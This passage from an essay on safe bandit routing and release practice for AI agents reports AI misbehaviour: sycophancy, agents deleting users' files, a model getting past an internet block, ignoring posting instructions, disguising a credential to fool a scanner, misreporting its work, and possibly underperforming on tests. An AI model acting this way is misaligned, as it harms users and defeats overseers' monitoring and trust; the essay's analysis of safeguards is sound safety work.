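A systematically lenient judge is more dangerous. He and colleagues simulated one that marked some of the bad host's wrong answers as right. The table gives the share of queries sent to a host below the floor when the cheapest host was bad from the start.

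| Wrong answers marked right | Judge scores the test questions | Test questions have known answers | Known answers, plus independent checks on 5% of live answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 72.6% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The steep rise follows from the certification rule, which requires a host to appear right 88% of the time. A host that is right 56% of the time appears right 87% of the time if the judge passes 70% of wrong answers, so it narrowly fails. If the judge passes 90% of them, the host appears right 96% of the time and qualifies.

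Known answers protect the first certification, but they don't help much if a host gets worse later, because the monitor then relies on the judge's ratings of the answers users receive. In that situation, at 90% leniency, 33% of queries still went to a bad host, and the independent checks reduced this to 7%.

### The live run and the price

He and colleagues also ran FACET for 36 hours on 12 real hosts of Llama-3.3-70B. It served 538 queries and sent 130 test questions. Traffic began on an anchor that cost $1.04 per million tokens and moved to a certified host at $0.21. Including the test questions, the run cost 57% less than using the anchor throughout, and 88.3% of the answers were correct.

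No host got worse during the run, so it tested certification but not failure detection. With a minimum of 12 answers, FACET wrongly rejected some hosts on the programming tasks, so he and colleagues raised the minimum to 20 and began to allow for sampling error.

FACET's caution costs money in other comparisons. Its closest competitor was sliding-window UCB, which rates each host using only its recent results. In the replay, FACET cost 29% more than sliding-window UCB but sent fewer queries to hosts below the floor (257 versus 296). The extra spending is worthwhile only if each query sent below the floor does at least as much damage as the price of about 17 ordinary queries. Compared with a router that never updated its first measurements, FACET's break-even point was only 1.5 ordinary queries.

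The figure of 17 is for each query sent to a bad host, and many of those queries still get a right answer. If the bad host is 40 points less accurate than the alternative, avoiding one more wrong answer takes more than 40 ordinary queries. He and his colleagues accept that a rival may be better for bulk work, where the company can retry a poor answer. They see more value in FACET when an answer leads to an action, such as running code or changing stored data.

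### Guarantees about satisfied users

Other routers guarantee a minimum share of satisfied users. Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees*, designed SLARouter for contracts that promise customers a certain success rate. For most requests, it picks the model with the lowest value of

V × cost + Q × (target − predicted chance of satisfying the user)

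V is a fixed weight on cost. Q rises when users are dissatisfied and falls when they are satisfied, much like the self-adjusting penalty in a constrained bandit. The router sometimes picks a model at random for a live user so that it can keep learning. With the experiments' setting, this would happen about 4,200 times in a million requests.

In practice, fewer than 5% of requests may get any feedback. When a request gets none, SLARouter updates Q with its own prediction instead. As a result, the proven limit on how far satisfaction can fall short of the target shrinks to zero as the run gets longer only if the predictions become perfect or every user gives feedback.

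Woisetschläger and colleagues tested the router on 11 sets of questions, using four sizes of one model family. The router received feedback on 20% of requests, and the satisfaction targets ranged from 45% to 96%. Its average satisfaction met every target, but the earlier router in *MESS+* (Woisetschläger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which assumes complete feedback, met only five. Some margins were tiny. On one set, the average was 65.1% against a target of 65%, with a spread of 2.6 points between runs, so some runs probably missed the target.

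On nine of the 11 sets, using one of the four models throughout would have met the target with less energy than the router. The benefit of the router is that the company doesn't have to know in advance which model that is.

Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning*, make a promise about the answers users actually receive. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least a chosen share of all answers must be satisfactory, which amounts to a limit on total harm. Their router needs a fallback model whose satisfaction rate is known and above the target. It picks the model with the lowest value of

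cost − λ × optimistic estimate of the chance of satisfying the user

where λ works like Q. The router also aims slightly above the target, because of luck. If a router's true satisfaction rate is exactly 80%, it falls short of 80% over 1,000 requests nearly half the time. To succeed 95% of the time, its true rate has to be about 82%. In simulations with these numbers, the full method met the requirement in almost every run. Without the added margin, or without adjusting λ, it almost never did.

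These simulations did not use the theorem's settings. For 1,000 requests, the theorem's margin is 0.47, which would raise the target from 80% to 127%. The target stays above 100% until a run has about 5,500 requests. The simulations used a margin of about 0.05 and shrank the allowance for uncertainty to 0.5% of its theoretical size. At that size, it covered only 83.4% of the observed errors. The good results are evidence that the tuned version can work, but the proof doesn't apply to it.

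### The file-deletion example

He and colleagues call a host catastrophic when its accuracy is very low. The degraded host gets 44% of the word problems wrong, so a few test questions reveal the fault, and a user can ask again elsewhere. The autonomous agent, by contrast, deletes files once in 20,000 sessions, and the user can't get them back.

Suppose the autonomous agent is also cheaper to run, and the company uses FACET with the careful agent as its anchor. The chance that 12 tests include no deletion is 99.94%. The autonomous agent completes more tasks, so FACET would soon certify it and send it nearly every user. The monitor would count each deletion the same as any other failed task. About 50 people would lose their files over a million sessions.

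A satisfaction guarantee can make matters worse. If the company promised that 63% of sessions would succeed, it would break the promise by using only the careful agent, which succeeds in 60%. The router would have to send at least half of the sessions to the autonomous agent, which would cause about 25 deletions.

Counting only deletions as unsatisfactory would not make the method of Anjarlekar and colleagues workable. With a cap of 1 in 100,000 and δ at 5%, the theorem's margin would raise the target above 100% for any run shorter than about 2 trillion sessions.

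When harm is rare and permanent, it still makes sense to test a new agent away from users while a trusted one serves them. But certifying the new agent would take about 300,000 tests without a failure instead of 12.

Certifying each task separately becomes more valuable. Suppose again that all the deletions come from an unusual type of disk, which appears in 1 session in 2,000 and carries a 10% risk. A company would have a 95% chance of seeing a deletion if it tested the agent on 29 such disks, but it would need about 60,000 tests with an ordinary mix of tasks. The company has to think of testing those disks, though. A method that groups tasks by their results, as Zhang and colleagues do, would have no basis for separating them, because every group looks equally safe before the first deletion.

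Sending unfamiliar tasks to the trusted agent also still helps, and it works before any deletion has occurred. Independently checking 5% of sessions helps much less because it would miss 19 of every 20 deletions, so the company would have to check every session. Monitoring users' sessions can stop further deletions but can't prevent the first one.

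## What would an AI product need before relying on these methods?

Before a company relies on any of these safeguards to protect its users, it has to check that its product meets the safeguard's assumptions. Six assumptions matter most for AI assistants and agents. The judgements in the table's last column rest mainly on incidents that companies and users described in 2025 and 2026.

| Assumption | Some methods that depend on it | Do AI assistants and agents meet it? |
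|---|---|---|
| The feedback records the catastrophe | Conservative, CVaR and constrained bandits, phased releases | Often not for harm done in conversation; more easily for deletions |
| A safe fallback exists | Conservative bandits, SOOPER, FACET | Usually, but switching to it takes time |
| The worst single loss is bounded, or the company can undo it | Conservative UCB, M-CVTS, CUCRL2 | Only where the agent cannot reach the backups |
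| Similar situations carry similar risk | SafeOpt, the learners that abstain or ask for help | Not reliably |
| The learner can ask someone competent | The learners that ask for help, permission prompts | Sometimes, if the person is present and the company listens |
| Evidence exists from outside live traffic | FACET | Yes, but it carries over poorly to new conditions |

### An A/B test that users liked

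In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before the full release. The update generally did well on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and recording their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how much they used the product. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and the A/B test's measures weren't detailed enough to reveal it.

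A bandit working from the same measures would probably have sent more users to the sycophantic version, because flattery earns good ratings. CVaR would not have helped either, because it focuses on the worst-rated sessions, and those are not the harmful ones. Someone whom the model encourages in a bad decision may well give it a thumbs-up. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement about the episode, in which the company admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

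Deletions are easier to record, since a company can compare a user's files before and after each session. It should do this itself rather than rely on the agent's report. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026, did not always accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. The new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than September's GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

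Incomplete records weaken every calculation that depends on them. If the company learned of only half the deletions, 300,000 sessions without a recorded deletion would show only that the true rate was below 1 in 50,000, twice the cap.

### Going back takes time

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it had a safe fallback in the previous version. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, watched the results over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full return to the old version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

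Conservative bandit algorithms rely on being able to return to the baseline in the next round. Suppose the company runs a million sessions a day, all with the autonomous agent, and needs 24 hours to move everyone back to the baseline at a steady pace. About 25 more people would lose their files after the company decided to switch.

An agent can also finish the damage before anyone reacts. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an agent that got around a block on internet access during training in September 2026. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) reports a developer's account that Claude Code deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. Only a check before each action could have saved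 them. SOOPER has such a check, but it needs an estimate of how much harm the action will do, and Claude Code had misunderstood which files it was deleting.

### A deletion with a backup, and one without

The developer's loss was serious partly because the same operation damaged his Git repository, which stores earlier versions of a project. The list of file names survived, but some of the data needed to rebuild the files did not. Much of the online discussion was about his lack of a remote copy.

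A law professor at the University of Chicago was luckier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he asked Claude to correct the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, a year of notes and his current syllabus were gone, but he later recovered them from Dropbox.

Backups can fail too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a Swedish television series that lost its finished edit. Unnamed sources blame an AI agent, while the broadcaster blames "the human factor". Because the backup system had also failed, the producers have to cut the whole season again from raw footage, which means months of extra work.

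In the file-deletion example, a backup can help more than any choice of algorithm. If the company can restore the files after 80% of deletions, the autonomous agent causes a permanent loss in 1 session in 100,000, which just meets the cap. Backups also need far fewer tests than agents. Fourteen successful test restores in a row give 95% confidence that restoring works at least 80% of the time. At the same confidence, 60,000 clean sessions limit an agent's deletion rate to 1 in 20,000. Together, these results support the same cap as 300,000 clean sessions, but with 90% confidence overall.

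This calculation assumes that the backup survives whatever deletes the files. The developer's Git repository was on the same computer as his files, and the same clean-up damaged both. The company would therefore have to store the backup where the agent has no permission to write, and test that it can restore files after the kinds of deletion an agent could cause.

Some actions can't be undone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods. During an internal test, OpenAI told it to post its results only in the company's chat system, but the model also published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants in the public contest that the test was based on had already seen the method, and several later record attempts used it. Nobody was hurt, but if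 the model had published a user's medical records, OpenAI couldn't have taken those back either.

### Tasks that look alike

Claude Code had completed ten repair tasks for the developer without trouble. The eleventh was to rebuild a test folder that was supposed to hold copies of his files. It contained 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but link to other locations on the computer, in this case the real files. When the agent cleared out the test folder, it followed the links and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 should have been deleted.

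A learner that judged similarity by the wording of the request would have treated this task as routine. SafeOpt would have certified it as safe from the ten successes, and the learners that abstain or ask for help would not have flagged it as unfamiliar. A distance measure that included links leading out of the folder would have distinguished this task from the earlier ones. But someone has to know beforehand that links matter, and the developer's case became news because nobody involved had thought of that.

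The same task can also become riskier when the model changes. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, while the long-running model often kept trying. In the contest test, it spent an hour looking for a way around the restriction before publishing its results, so a half-hour test would have shown nothing wrong. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. The risk per action is therefore likely to change as a company raises an agent's action limit step by step, as safe-set expansion would.

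### Experts who were right and lost the argument

The mentor theorems assume that the learner does what the mentor does. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, although none named sycophancy as the problem. The company weighed their doubts against the good test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI had asked competent people, but it had no rule that gave their answer enough weight. It has since committed to blocking releases over such doubts even when A/B tests look good.

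An agent may have nobody to ask while it is working, as when the law professor was at lunch. People who do see permission prompts approve most of them. For its long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole run rather than single actions, so people get fewer and better questions. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That judgement looks too lenient in one case, where the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop, and the command did nothing only because it timed out. A company that counts near misses like this as minor loses the early evidence they provide.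 OpenAI had seen no serious breach in the several weeks since it restored limited internal access, but it did not publish a detection rate.

### Do pre-release tests hold up when conditions change?

Tests before release are the only way to gather evidence without exposing users to harm, so a product has to rely mostly on them. OpenAI's existing tests missed the long-running model's failures. The company found them during limited internal use, paused access, wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong, and then restored access. It acknowledges that test conditions will never perfectly match real use.

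Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra never tried to exceed its authorised scope, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 48% of cases when it ran without safeguards. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Both results may be correct, since the tests put the models in different situations. A company that had seen only one of them would have been too confident in its ranking of the two models.

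Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, measured how well a choice based on safety tests carries over to other requests. They used published results for 44 models on 393 requests designed to elicit harmful answers. They picked the model with the lowest harm on one part of the requests, then compared it on the rest with the model that did the least harm there. In one version, they split the requests at random. In the other, they held back whole categories, so the chosen model faced kinds of request that had played no part in the choice. The table gives the extra harm from choosing in advance, in percentage points.

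| Models to choose from | Requests split at random | Unseen categories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| 44 | about 3 | 11.3 |

With all 44 models as candidates and requests from unseen categories, the model that had looked safest gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the new requests. For every group of unseen categories, some model gave no harmful answers, but nobody could have identified it in advance. On AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers hide instructions in the material an agent reads, the loss from choosing in advance rose seven- to ninefold when whole groups of tasks were new.

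The exact numbers deserve some caution because the chat data cover only seven categories, AI models judged the answers, and a single group of categories accounted for much of the gap with two models. Still, the random split resembles most companies' practice of testing an agent on a sample of last month's tasks, and it made the results look much better.

Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. The GPT-6.2 card, as thezvi quotes it, reports more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that the model sensed it was being tested and in effect underperformed on some tests of dangerous biological knowledge, whether or not it chose to. That is only one reading of mixed results. If this happens with safety tests, a larger test won't correct it, because every extra session has the same bias.

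One response is to make the test resemble real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misbehaviour from simulated deployment on more than 54,000 tasks from internal traffic for Codex, its programming agent. Simulated deployment deals with the unfamiliar conditions better than a fixed set of questions does, but this sample is too small for the file-deletion example. Even 54,000 tasks without a deletion would leave a rate of 1 in 18,000 plausible, slightly worse than the autonomous agent's.

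Outsiders may find gaps a developer has overlooked. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI has agreed to give four evaluators deep access to its internal systems. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. The evaluators' reports are still to come.

### First position: put a large price on catastrophe

People who accept that these assumptions are shaky still disagree about what to do. One option is to keep a single score and subtract a very large penalty for each catastrophe. The best argument for this is that every company that lets an agent work with files accepts some risk, and a penalty makes the company weigh that risk against the benefit. Rai quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling reporters that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

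A fixed cap on risk can lead to poor choices that a penalty for each catastrophe would avoid. Suppose we compare the careful agent with two others and count one deletion as equal to 10,000 lost tasks.

| Agent | Sessions completed | Deletion rate | Meets a cap of 1 in 100,000? | Score with the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 60% | 0 | Yes | 0.60 |
| Rival A | 61% | 1 in 150,000 | Yes | 0.54 |
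| Rival B | 90% | 1 in 90,000 | No | 0.79 |

The cap would let the company replace the careful agent with Rival A, which completes one extra task per hundred sessions but deletes people's files. It would exclude Rival B, which does far more good but carries slightly more risk than the cap allows. Using the price instead, the company would reject A and accept B.

The main objection is that a penalty is reliable only while the rest of the score stays the same. GPT-4o's training combined many reward signals. The April update added one based on users' ratings, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The same can happen to the file-deletion company. With a penalty of 2,000 tasks per deletion, the autonomous agent scores 0.66 − 0.10 = 0.56 and the careful agent wins. Suppose the product team then adds users' ratings to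 the score, and the autonomous agent earns 0.1 more from them per session. It scores 0.66 and gets the traffic, even though the penalty is the same.

Even a very high price, as before, takes effect only after the first deletion.

### Second position: set a hard limit

With a hard limit, no amount of success elsewhere can make up for a violation. GPT-6.1 Astra shows why a product might want one. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want from an agent, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI held the model back because it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. Jain described a minimum standard that the model had failed to meet, although she spoke of a trade-off. Enforcing that standard meant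 a delay of about seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

However, a limit restricts only the actions it names. A cap on deletions, for example, would not stop an agent from overwriting a user's thesis with an empty document. Many controls on agents also check one action at a time, and OpenAI found that its long-running model could get past such controls with a series of steps that each looked acceptable. In one case the model disguised an access credential so that an automated scanner would not recognise it, and stated that this was the purpose.

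If the only requirement is a limit on harm, an agent can also meet it by being useless. Among the 44 models that Bhatti and Vaddina compared, the one with the lowest harm refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the typical model. Constrained bandits avoid this by maximising reward under the limit, but in the file-deletion example an average of 2.5 people still lost their files before such a learner stopped using the autonomous agent. The limit therefore works better as a condition for entering a live experiment than as a rule during one.

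### Third position: let bandits choose only among cleared versions

The third option is to keep any version that might cause a catastrophe out of live experiments and let the bandit choose only among versions that have passed a separate review. If the review is right, every remaining mistake is repairable, and the company can use ordinary Thompson sampling without the special safeguards. Suppose the company has cleared two sets of instructions for the careful agent, which completes the task in 60% of sessions with one set and 62% with the other. Sending 100,000 users to the worse set means 2,000 fewer completed tasks, and regret is a sensible measure of that loss because those users can try again.

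Bhatti and Vaddina's results offer some support for separating the two decisions. They trained a router to pick the safest model for each request. In 82% to 91% of their comparisons on unseen categories, it sent every request to the model that had looked safest in earlier tests. Choosing a model for each request therefore added little safety beyond choosing a good one at the start.

The objection is that a review can miss problems its tests don't detect. GPT-4o's sycophantic update passed OpenAI's tests, and a bandit with no safeguards of its own would then have spread it faster than a cautious release. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so some problems will appear only in real use. A supporter of clearance can accept this and make the last stage of the review a small, monitored release with restorable files. People, rather than ratings, would then decide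 when to release a version more widely. OpenAI took a step in this direction with GPT-6 Astra by first opening the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a group of testers.

Some staff at the AI companies would go further. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays a report by the news site Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. The options discussed included keeping future frontier models in-house and halting the training of still more advanced ones, though neither company has announced such a policy for its whole next generation. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not eliminate the risk. The long-running model published its results during an internal test, and the agent that got around the internet block was still in training. When OpenAI resumed training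 its most capable systems after that incident, it had cut off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Clearance also takes a lot of testing, because it applies to whole versions. OpenAI had tested the changes in the GPT-4o update separately, and each had looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that the combination may have tipped the model into sycophancy. If a product team wants its bandit to try every combination of five on/off settings, such as memory, that makes 32 versions. Clearing all of them for a deletion rate below 1 in 100,000 would take a total of 9.6 million test sessions without a failure. A company that takes clearance seriously will have to give its bandits far fewer arms than the software could offer, or vary only settings that cannot affect what the agent can delete.
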